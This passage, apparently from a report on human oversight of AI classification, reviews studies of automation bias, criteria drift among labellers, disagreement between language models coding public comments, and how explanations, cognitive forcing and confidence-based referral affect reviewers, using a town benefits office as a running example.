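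In the heart-sound experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Judging first did not help here either, since eight of these 18 had judged first and ten had seen the AI's answers from the start.

A decline in the AI's accuracy is hard to see from individual cases because reviewers notice only that they disagree with it more often. The physician who is right 80% of the time, and makes her mistakes independently of the AI, disagrees with it in 26% of cases when it is 90% accurate and in 44% when it is 60% accurate. Over ten recordings, that is an increase from about three disagreements to about four. Unless someone tells her the correct answers, she can't know whether the AI's accuracy has dropped or her own has.

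In one of the experiments that Liu reanalysed, people chose chess moves with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 rounds. In the next five rounds, their share of good moves dropped from 70% to 21%, about what they would have achieved by copying the AI every time. They then began to adjust, and the share rose to 33% in the last five rounds, but the experiment ended too soon to show how far it would have recovered. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so they had not lost their own ability.

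A model's decline can go unnoticed in hospitals too. Sánchez discusses a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using. An independent evaluation scored it 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians may notice when a prediction plainly contradicts a patient's condition, but routine use had not revealed the model's decline across patients. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to find such problems because they can monitor results for many patients.

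### A false category that survived the evidence

Physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) kept relying on a meaningless classification even though they received feedback after every decision. Such feedback should make it easier to find out that a system is wrong.

In each of two experiments, physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the treatment and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The label made no difference to the chance of recovery. The treatment worked in the first experiment, which had 105 participants, but had no effect in the second, which had 118.

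| | Treatment that worked | Treatment that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

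No single patient's case could prove the classification wrong. A "highly sensitive" patient who stayed ill might just have been unlucky. A physician who overrode that patient's label with "less sensitive" would have replaced one meaningless label with another. To discover the problem, she had to compare the two groups and conclude that they did not differ. The remedy was to merge the categories, which overriding individual labels could not do.

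The physicians' own choices made that comparison harder. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and 14 of the "less sensitive" ones. Anyone who only counted recoveries would think the AI had been right, although the difference came entirely from the physician's decisions about whom to treat. If the physician had treated everyone, about 21 patients in each group would have recovered.

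In the second experiment, the two groups had the same expected number of recoveries, but physicians who counted only successes after treatment could still be misled, because they would have seen about 16 among "highly sensitive" patients and 8 among the others. In both experiments, Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients rated the treatment as more effective for those patients. This correlation does not establish what caused the ratings.

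Some of the apparent error may come from the wording of the question. The correct ratings, 50 and 0, are the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it, in percentage points. A physician who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered would have answered 70 in both experiments, close to the actual ratings for "highly sensitive" patients. But she should then have answered 70 for the "less sensitive" patients too, so the gap between the groups is still a mistake.

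Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the disease. Doctors learn to follow established systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these physicians whether the AI had been validated. This is a good defence of their first few decisions, but it is less convincing for their ratings, which they gave after seeing how all 60 patients fared.

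## Revising the categories themselves

The invented disease had one category too many, but real schemes often lack a category they need. When Larson and Leach audited their scanned documents, the most common problem was that no category fitted. A reviewer who may only override labels cannot fix either problem, because both require changing the categories.

### What an override cannot repair

A caseworker who can switch a case between "single household" and "joint household" still cannot accurately record a benefits applicant whose former husband moved in for four months to nurse her. "Single household" gives her the higher payment but records that she lives alone, so an inspector who finds a second adult there may suspect fraud. "Joint household" records that he lives there but treats the two as a couple and cuts her payment.

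The problem grows as similar cases arrive. One caseworker calls such applicants single because she thinks the payment matters most, while a colleague calls them joint because he thinks the record should show who lives there. An auditor who compares their decisions may conclude that one of them is careless. If the town retrains its classifier on these decisions, the training data will include nearly identical files with opposite labels. A "none of these" option would help a little, but it would group the carers with every other case that doesn't fit, and someone would still have to read those files to notice what some of them have in common.

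### Standards that form while people label

People often discover which categories they need only by looking at cases. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "concept evolution" for when a person's idea of a category changes as she labels, making her labels inconsistent. The slides *better machine learning through data* illustrate how common this is with nine machine-learning experts who labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label 81.7% of the time, so each changed about 37 labels.

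For six of the nine, significantly more changes went in one direction than the other. Careless mistakes would move about as many pages into a category as out of it, so these six had probably changed their idea of what belonged in the category.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy was to let people sort cases into their own groups within the fixed categories. Someone looking for travel pages might put pages about airline jobs in a separate group and decide later whether they count. If she changes her mind, she can move the whole group instead of finding each page again. People labelled more consistently with this method than with ordinary labelling.

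In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) described a similar process, which they named criteria drift, among people who judge the output of language models. Their nine participants had all built software with such models. A model had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria for a good list, with suggestions from the researchers' software, and graded lists as good or bad. The software then looked for automatic checks that matched their grades. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

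The participants needed criteria to grade the lists, but they also discovered their criteria through grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad list, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. One participant noticed that some lists contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and began to wonder whether names taken from hashtags were acceptable at all. Two others had required every item on a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require this only of most items.

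The participant had not foreseen the hashtag question, and answering it would make the standard more precise. The proper-noun rule, however, became looser to fit what the model tended to produce. Similarly, a caseworker who sees the model treat lodgers as partners two hundred times might come to believe that living with a lodger counts as a "joint household". This would resemble anchoring on a single suggested label, but it would happen more slowly and be harder to detect because her own definition would have changed.

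In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) observed both kinds of change. Five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used such services and five language models wrote criteria for answers to questions about nutrition or algebra, first from the question alone and again after reading three answers. The experts often added criteria to correct a fault in an answer. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer had recommended it.

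But all the groups also wrote criteria that described the answers they had read. After reading an answer that opened with a verdict on a breakfast cereal, another dietitian required answers to give the verdict right away. She may have recognised a good idea or mistaken a feature of one answer for a standard. The study cannot separate the effect of reading answers from that of extra time, because nobody spent the second phase only thinking about the question.

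### When the standard changes, so do the old labels

If a reviewer's standards depend on the cases she has seen, she cannot write down all her standards beforehand, and the labels she gave before a change reflect a standard she no longer holds. Suppose she grades 100 lists. For the first 60, she requires every item to be a proper noun and rejects 24 lists. Then she decides that only most items need to be proper nouns, which would let 15 of those 24 pass. Until she regrades those 15, a model that follows her present standard perfectly will agree with only 85 of her 100 grades. Several participants in Shankar and colleagues' study went back and changed earlier grades.

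Newer software can do some of this work. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, built a system called Attune, which gives cases numerical scores, such as 1 to 4 for the severity of an injury, instead of named categories. It works in four steps:

1. A language model compares pairs of cases and gives reasons for each verdict.
2. The system condenses the reasons into criteria, such as whether a patient is unresponsive.
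3. It finds the set of scores that contradicts the fewest comparisons, counting a broken tie double.
4. It summarises the scores as rules, which the user can edit along with the criteria.

After each edit, the system rescores all the cases. In one demonstration, a clinician moves a patient with respiratory distress from score 1 to score 3, and two other patients with the same problem move up as well, whereas an override would have corrected only the first patient's score. She can inspect the changes before continuing.

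Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with an automatically improved prompt that received the same written scoring rules. Attune matched the expert score for 86% of 86 injured patients and 58% of 500 essays, while the prompt matched it for 78% of the patients and 41% of the essays. The researchers translated the rules into Attune's criteria by hand, which may have helped Attune.

Eight experts in fields such as medicine and law also tried the system. Most added or deleted a few criteria at the start and then rarely returned to them. An emergency surgeon, for example, added the patient's age because blood loss is more dangerous for children.

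This is weak evidence against criteria drift. The experts worked for only 35 to 40 minutes, and they kept adjusting the rules that combined the criteria. They could not edit a criterion's definition, and several tried to get around this by deleting the criterion and adding it again. Some felt reassured that Attune's list was complete when a criterion they had added applied to none of the cases. That was a good reason to drop the criterion, but the list could still have been missing criteria that neither they nor the model had thought of.

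### Four models and 1,260 public comments

When US agencies invite comments on proposed rules, officials may see thousands of letters only as a table of themes, so the choice of categories matters. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four language models each classify the same 1,260 comments on a rule about the foods that shops must stock to accept payments from SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium.

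First, each model described the main argument of each comment in one or two words of its own. It did this five times, with different wordings of the instruction, and its most frequent theme counted as its vote. Then the models chose from a rubric of 17 categories, such as "Perishability" and "Free Market", which nutrition researchers had developed from 303 of the same comments. Each model classified the comments ten times with this rubric.

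| How the four models' votes compared | Own labels | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed on whether the comment supports the rule | 6.3% | 8.7% |

A conventional accuracy test would have missed most of this. When Najera and colleagues checked only whether the models could tell supporters from opponents, all four were right on about 93% to 96% of 150 comments that the researchers had labelled. Yet GPT-5.4 sorted the comments into an average of 237 themes, and Mistral into 137. An agency choosing between these two models on accuracy alone would have got quite different pictures of what the public had written, depending on which it chose.

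### Did the rubric suppress disagreement?

Najera and colleagues argue that the rubric suppressed deep disagreement without resolving it. This is partly true by design, because the rubric allows only one main argument. If a shopkeeper complains about both spoiled fruit and lost profits, the table omits one of the complaints, even if all four models make the same choice.

More agreement among the models did not mean that they had chosen the right category. Gemini chose the same rubric category as the researchers for 70% of the 150 test comments, GPT-5.4 for 63%, Llama for 55% and Mistral for 41%. Some of the remaining differences between models are therefore probably mistakes in applying the rubric, although the researchers' labels are only one interpretation.

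But a rubric can suppress only disagreement that exists, and the 78.3% figure almost certainly overstates how much the models disagreed. One comment that Najera and colleagues give as an example of deep disagreement received labels such as "Reduced Access", "Access Concerns", "Access" and "Food Access". All four models classified the writer as opposing the rule because it would make food harder to get. A rubric that replaces these labels with "Reduced Food Access" only standardises the wording.

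The rubric may also have created disagreement by having separate entries for "Food access" and "Access to Healthy Food". Using the rubric, the models split between two categories on one short comment in favour of the rule. In a later part of the study, their own labels for that comment were similar: "healthy access", "Food Access" and, twice, "Healthy food access".

Form letters make the percentages even harder to interpret. Of the 1,260 comments, 475 were near-copies of nine campaign letters, an average of more than 50 copies each. The table counts every copy, so one popular letter on which all four models agree can add several percentage points to the top row. Counting each distinct letter once might give quite different percentages.

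The rubric did hide some arguments, but these figures don't measure how much real disagreement it hid. A direct test would be to have several people freely describe comments on which the rubric produced agreement. If their descriptions differed in substance, the rubric would have hidden a real disagreement. Najera and colleagues included ten such comments in their next study, but they do not report those results separately.

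### One annotator revises 21 labels

In that study, Najera and colleagues selected 40 comments, ten from each row of the table as it stood with the rubric. An annotator wrote free-form labels for them without seeing any model's output, and the four models labelled them independently. Each model then saw the others' labels and could revise its own. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds, with quotations from the comments as evidence, and could keep their own label, take a model's label or write a new one.

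| | Kept its framing | Moved to another labeller's framing | Moved to a new framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 5 | 12 |

The annotator revised 21 of her 40 labels, 12 of them towards framings that the models had offered in the first round. A reviewer who could only choose from those framings could not have made the other nine revisions.

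In one comment, a trainee dietitian who supported the rule wrote that millions of families could not improve their health because of "financial limitations and lack of access to healthy foods". GPT-5.4 and Gemini labelled this "healthy food access", and their labels changed little after that. Llama's label changed from "Health Benefits" to "Nutrition Access", and Mistral's from "healthier food access" to "food insecurity reduction".

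The annotator's first label was "Proposal improves health of less-affluent people". She changed it to "Proposal improves population health outcomes", a framing no model had used, because a quotation that one of the models had picked out persuaded her that the first label was too narrow. But the trainee had written specifically about families with little money, and the new label leaves them out. The old label would have been more useful to an official who wanted to know whether people saw the rule as a help to the poor.

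Najera and colleagues say that their counts describe how labellers revise and do not measure whether the labels improved. The study also had only one annotator, so her habits cannot be separated from those of people in general. Another annotator might have revised five labels, or thirty. The original annotator might also have changed some of her labels on a second reading even without the models, as the experts did with their 200 pages.

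The nine new framings are also less independent of the models than they seem. They count as new because nobody had used them in the first round, but the annotator had also seen the models' second-round labels, which contained new framings too.

The counts also depend on which labels the researchers treated as equivalent. Software first grouped similar labels, and the researchers then merged some groups by hand, which reduced Llama's new framings from 20 to 12.

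### Software for changing a scheme

An annotator who writes her own labels can invent a category for one comment, but she needs help to find the other comments that belong in it. Scholastic, a program that Hong, Ruppert and colleagues (2022) designed with researchers who interpret texts, is meant to help with this. The researcher marks passages, gives them her own codes, picks out the important words and groups the codes into categories. When she asks for an update, a statistical model sorts the whole collection again and must keep words with the same code together. The designers chose not to show names or keywords for the clusters of documents, so that she forms her own idea of them first.

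Two researchers tried Scholastic for 90 minutes each on 2,615 recipe posts, looking for stories about personal relationships. Only one had time to see an updated model, which took about 11 minutes to compute. That researcher had expected posts with the same code to move together, but they still appeared in different clusters. The likely reason is that the codes constrain how the model groups words, and documents that share one word group can differ in everything else.

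LLooM, a 2024 tool, starts with a collection of texts and has a language model propose concepts that recur in them. Chopra and colleagues point out that these concepts need not cover every case or exclude one another. That suits someone exploring a collection, but a benefits office has to place every applicant in a category and pay her one rate.

Changes to a scheme can also have effects that the person making them doesn't see. Crisan and Correll (2021), in *User Ex Machina*, simulated what happens when people adjust a topic model, a statistical model that sorts documents by the words that tend to occur together. They used 9,160 Reuters news articles that already had topic labels and ran 167 simulations, each with one change, such as merging topics, splitting a topic or removing rare words. To measure the impact of a change, they took eight measures of the model's quality and averaged the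 differences from the original model:

*S* = (|*b*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*b*<sub>8</sub> − *r*<sub>8</sub>|) / 8

Here *b* is a measure before the change and *r* is the same measure after it. An *S* of 0 means nothing changed. The largest value, 0.19, came from removing all words that appeared in fewer than 10% of the articles. Changes to how the text was prepared generally had more effect than merging or splitting topics, although many such programs offer users merging and splitting. A chart of the largest topics often looked much the same after a change, so a user could easily miss the effect.

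The simulated users merged and split topics at random, and nearly all their changes made the model worse. This is weak evidence about reviewers who have a reason for their changes. Several of the measures also compared the result with Reuters' existing labels, so an editor who merged two topics because she thought the distinction useless could score worse on them even if she had improved the scheme. Any organisation that tests a revised scheme against labels from the old one will have the same problem.

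### What revision costs

Revising the categories makes figures from different periods hard to compare. Suppose the town labels 4,000 applications "joint household" in June, adds the category "temporary carer" on 1 July, and labels 3,700 applications "joint household" in July, out of the same total number of applications. Fewer couples may have applied, or some applications that would have been labeled "joint household" in June may now be labeled "temporary carer".

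To find out, the town could relabel a random sample of June's joint households under the new scheme. If 30 out of 500 turn out to be temporary carers, the new category accounts for about 240 of the missing 300. But with a sample of that size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 160 to 320, so the new category might explain the entire fall. A larger sample would narrow that range but take more of the caseworkers' time.

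Revision can also lead people to treat similar cases differently. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues consider this perhaps good labelling practice, but a poor way to teach software what the participant wanted.

Consistency matters more in a benefits office, since two applicants in the same situation have a claim to the same payment. But if the old label was wrong, continuing to use it increases the number of people who receive the wrong amount. The town could make its decisions both consistent and correct by reopening the old cases. That is much more work than regrading a few lists of names, and the old files may not record what the new category depends on, such as how long a guest meant to stay.

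Third, revising a category reduces legal certainty, which is people's ability to know in advance how a rule will apply to them. An applicant may have turned her former husband away because she asked in May whether he could stay with her and was told that they would then count as a joint household. If caseworkers changed the definition whenever an unusual file persuaded them, she could not rely much on any answer she received. It also matters whether a change helps or harms the people affected. The town can pay carers what they would have received under the new rule, but asking people to repay money they were entitled to under the old one would be much harder to justify.

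Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to the work of courts, where standards keep developing as new cases come in, and they suspect that criteria may never settle completely. Their study of nine people working for less than an hour cannot establish that. The comparison also leaves out how courts limit the harm from changing standards. Judges publish their reasons, and a new interpretation doesn't normally reopen every old judgment. A reviewer who quietly changes "all" to "most" in a criterion leaves no such record. The town could follow the courts' practice more closely if caseworkers proposed changes, an authorized official adopted them on fixed dates, and every label was marked with the version of the scheme used to produce it.

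Agencies that sort public comments have an easier alternative. Najera and colleagues recommend keeping each model's label next to the model's name, so that officials can see several readings of the same letter. An agency can do this because it doesn't have to settle on one theme per letter, whereas the town has to decide on a payment.

The town can still do much of its revising before anyone's money depends on the result. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everybody should have to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. Caseworkers could likewise try a draft scheme on 300 old files. This would reveal the common gaps, but the sample would more likely than not miss a type of household that makes up one in 500 applications. The town would then find out about its temporary carers only after the scheme was in force. At that point, each month's delay leaves more of them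 with a label that doesn't fit, and each change unsettles decisions the town has already made.

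## Changing what reviewers see and when they see it

After the town settles its categories, it has to decide what a caseworker sees on her screen and in what order. Most attempts to improve review change one or the other. Researchers can test such changes by showing different screens to different people, and the results have often been disappointing.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help a reviewer reject a label when the model chose it for a bad reason. Sun (2026) describes several kinds in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Highlights mark the parts of the input that most affected the model's output. One way to find them is to delete each word in turn and measure how much the output changes. Written explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences. Some models also write out intermediate steps, often called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

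For an applicant with a lodger, the software might highlight the monthly transfers, or write that two adults share an address and regularly exchange money. In terms of data-frame theory, highlights help a caseworker notice data, and written reasons help her elaborate a frame. But the frame is usually the one implied by the model's label. If the label is "joint household", the software will highlight the transfers and may leave the lodger's contract unmarked. Sun also warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

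People in early studies made better decisions with AI explanations than alone, which seemed to show that the explanations worked. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their results. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition.

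On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting that answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, they tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes on their own.

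Bansal and colleagues prepared the explanations for the law questions by hand because they found no software that could write reasonable ones. Language models now write them on request. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds, with 25 people in each condition. Each person saw eight difficult questions in maths, physics or chemistry, each with an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Four of the eight answers were. The participants had finished high school but could seldom solve the problems themselves.

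| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues found that one-sided arguments raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw neither a trace nor an argument. These figures only loosely support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

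Reviewers who saw arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but this result is also uncertain. Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and a gap of 7 points between two groups of that size would arise by chance about three times in ten.

Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. When they called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

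### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking. If checking takes about as much work as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer. The researchers tested this in five maze experiments. An AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route as a coloured line, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

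In mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, the line made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, but in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, they did so less often with the line. Following a line through a huge maze is far less work than searching for the exit, whereas in a small maze it saves little work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a benefit in the medium mazes but didn't find one, so their theory doesn't yet specify how hard a task must be for an explanation to help. In further experiments, people caught more errors when the explanation was easier to follow than a written list of turns, and when correct answers earned more money.

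In a maze, a line through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, but few explanations of benefits decisions show an error so clearly. "The two adults regularly exchange money" is true even if the money is rent, so checking it wouldn't reveal a wrong label. "No rental contract found" would be more useful, because a caseworker can look for the contract and reject the label if she finds one. An explanation of this kind saves time when it replaces a long search, but otherwise it just adds to what she has to read.

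Checking probably gets harder as answers get more complex. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for checking information that an AI extracted from documents: the full source text, selected passages and a written explanation. It reports preliminary evidence that people relied on the AI less appropriately when the answers were complex.

### Judging before seeing the label

Another approach is to delay showing the model's label. Doctors have long used checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requirements to rule out an alternative first. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick judgement and make a person think the case through. The delay lets a caseworker decide which facts to start from before the model's label influences how she sees the case.

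Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking 199 people to look at photos of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and pick a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others worked with one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds for it.

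| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. People rejected more bad suggestions and, it seems, more good ones. This can be worthwhile if accepting a wrong label does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

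When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved complete answers (both ingredient and replacement) only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A manager who chooses software based on staff preference might therefore choose the wrong version.

Each design takes a different amount of time. A wait of 30 seconds adds 50 minutes to every 100 files, unless the caseworker reads the file meanwhile. If she must decide first, she does all the work she would have done without the model and then compares the results, so the model can improve her accuracy but not save her time. Clicking a button adds a second. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so their experiment gives no reason to choose the slower ones,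 although it may have been too small to detect a modest advantage.

Later evidence has done little to strengthen the case for cognitive forcing. Judging first brought no clear benefit in the heart-sound experiment. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that forcing and similar measures reduce overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the method to writing with AI and cautions that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

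### Evidence for and against each label

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that a delayed recommendation is still a recommendation. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision software works like Bluster, but when Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred him.

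Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, works like Prudence. Zheng and colleagues based their skin-cancer prototype on it. In Miller's own example, which also concerns a skin lesion, the software narrows seven possible categories to three without saying which is best. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

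This helps reviewers compare frames, a process that a single label tends to cut short. Miller builds directly on the data-frame theory and cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best ones committed to a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. A list of counterevidence is most useful to someone who works this way.

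The method also takes more time, because a caseworker choosing between two labels has to read evidence for and against each one, four sets in all, instead of the single set in an ordinary explanation. Miller recommends it for important, infrequent decisions and admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He argues for the design but does not test it with users.

The closest tests of Miller's proposal are only partly encouraging. Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting the evidence for both answers did no better than showing confidence alone. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants made the fewest wrong acceptances when they saw arguments on both sides, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both studies also saw the AI's answer, so neither study tested Miller's main idea of withholding it. A fair test would give two groups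 the same evidence and show the AI's answer to only one.

Evaluative AI is also limited by its list of candidate hypotheses. Software with only the categories "single household" and "joint household" can assemble evidence for both without ever suggesting that the second adult is a temporary carer. Miller also wants people to explore their own hypotheses, which would help if the software could find evidence about a category it wasn't trained on.

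### Showing confidence and sending only doubtful cases

A confidence figure takes a second to read and gives a caseworker a reason to question the label, though it doesn't show her what might be wrong with it. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study did well when they saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, but nobody saw the answer without the figure, so the AI's answers alone might have produced the same improvement. Buçinca and colleagues showed some people a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" whenever the AI was unsure. These people did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

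Bansal and colleagues also combined confidence with explanations. When the AI's confidence was high, people saw highlights only for its answer, and when it was low, they saw highlights for the opposite answer too. People then agreed less often with the low-confidence answers, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because someone who doubts a label still has to work out the right one.

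An organisation can use the AI's confidence to decide which cases people see, instead of displaying it to them, as in the two-threshold policy that Muric and Minton analysed. The AI got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right. If people had seen only the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, they would have seen seven of its eight errors.

Suppose people had read only the doubtful half, without help, and had been right 82% of the time, as they were on all 50 reviews. They would have got about 20.5 of those 25 right. The AI got 24 of the other 25 right, so overall accuracy would have been 89%. People were just as accurate when they checked all 50 reviews with the AI's help, so referral would have halved their work without reducing accuracy. This estimate is probably optimistic, because reviews that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people.

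This approach leaves some errors unreviewed. If the town handled 10,000 applications with the same error rates, 5,000 would go through automatically, and 200 of those would have a wrong label that nobody had checked. The true number could be far higher or lower, since one error in 25 is compatible with any rate from almost zero to about 20%. The errors may also follow a pattern. If the classifier is confident that lodgers are partners, most lodgers' cases will never reach a caseworker. Overrides won't accumulate, so the town will have no sign that its model or its categories need attention.

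The usual safeguard is to send people a random sample of the confident cases as well. A sample of 300 files would contain about 12 errors if the error rate were 4%. Reviewing it at ten minutes a file would take 50 hours, most of them spent on files with nothing wrong. This makes the sample an obvious target for cuts when budgets are tight, even though it is the only part of the arrangement that can reveal errors in the confident cases.

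### What reviewers asked for

Experimenters usually decide what help reviewers need. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* instead asked twelve people with experience of marking students' work in psychology or computer science what help they needed. They first checked an AI's marks for 82 answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing the results. They soon found this hopeless and frustrating, and after some reflection they preferred to concentrate on groups such as answers with no points or full points, or students whom the AI had only just failed. One participant wanted to "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". These are forms of selective referral in which the reviewer chooses the cases.

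The four groups then designed their own screens. They wanted to know exactly what their job was, how the AI reached its marks and where it was weak. They also wanted to do something worthwhile and to talk to other reviewers. Two groups removed the accept button for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the whole task, so that nobody would feel obliged to mark everything again. This saves time, but the records then don't distinguish an answer that a reviewer considered from one that she never opened. Some wanted a talkative AI colleague with a human name or a dancing penguin, although the researchers warn that a humanlike AI could make reviewers more biased.

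These were wishes after a single session, and nobody measured whether the new screens would help people find errors. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real review job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each tutor commented on at least five a week. After two months, the researchers added six features to the software, and the tutors used them for about three weeks.

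The tutors most liked a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. The filter made a repetitive job more bearable, but tutors used it to pick the conversations they found most stimulating, and serious mistakes can occur in dull ones. A tool that helps reviewers stay attentive can therefore leave gaps in coverage, which is another reason to assign some cases at random.

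Sharing conversations helped in a different way. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. Several tutors asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that software can display a standard and show reviewers where they disagree, but that somebody in charge has to decide what the standard is. Ruth, the caseworker who counted lodgers as partners, would not have learned what the regulations meant from a better screen unless someone had put the rule on it.

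The tutors' most persistent complaint was that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, mainly to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing. Tutors valued this and wanted it done continuously. The study had only eight tutors, who also had other duties and exams approaching, so it cannot establish how much each feature helped. It does show that reviewers can doubt their work is worth doing even when they are free to organise it and find the workload manageable.

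### Correcting a model and trusting it

A natural response to the tutors' complaint is to let reviewers correct the model and tell them it learns from their corrections. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) studied how this affects people's opinion of the system. In the first experiment, 107 people checked 90 images in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes. Half believed the system was learning from their answers, but its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

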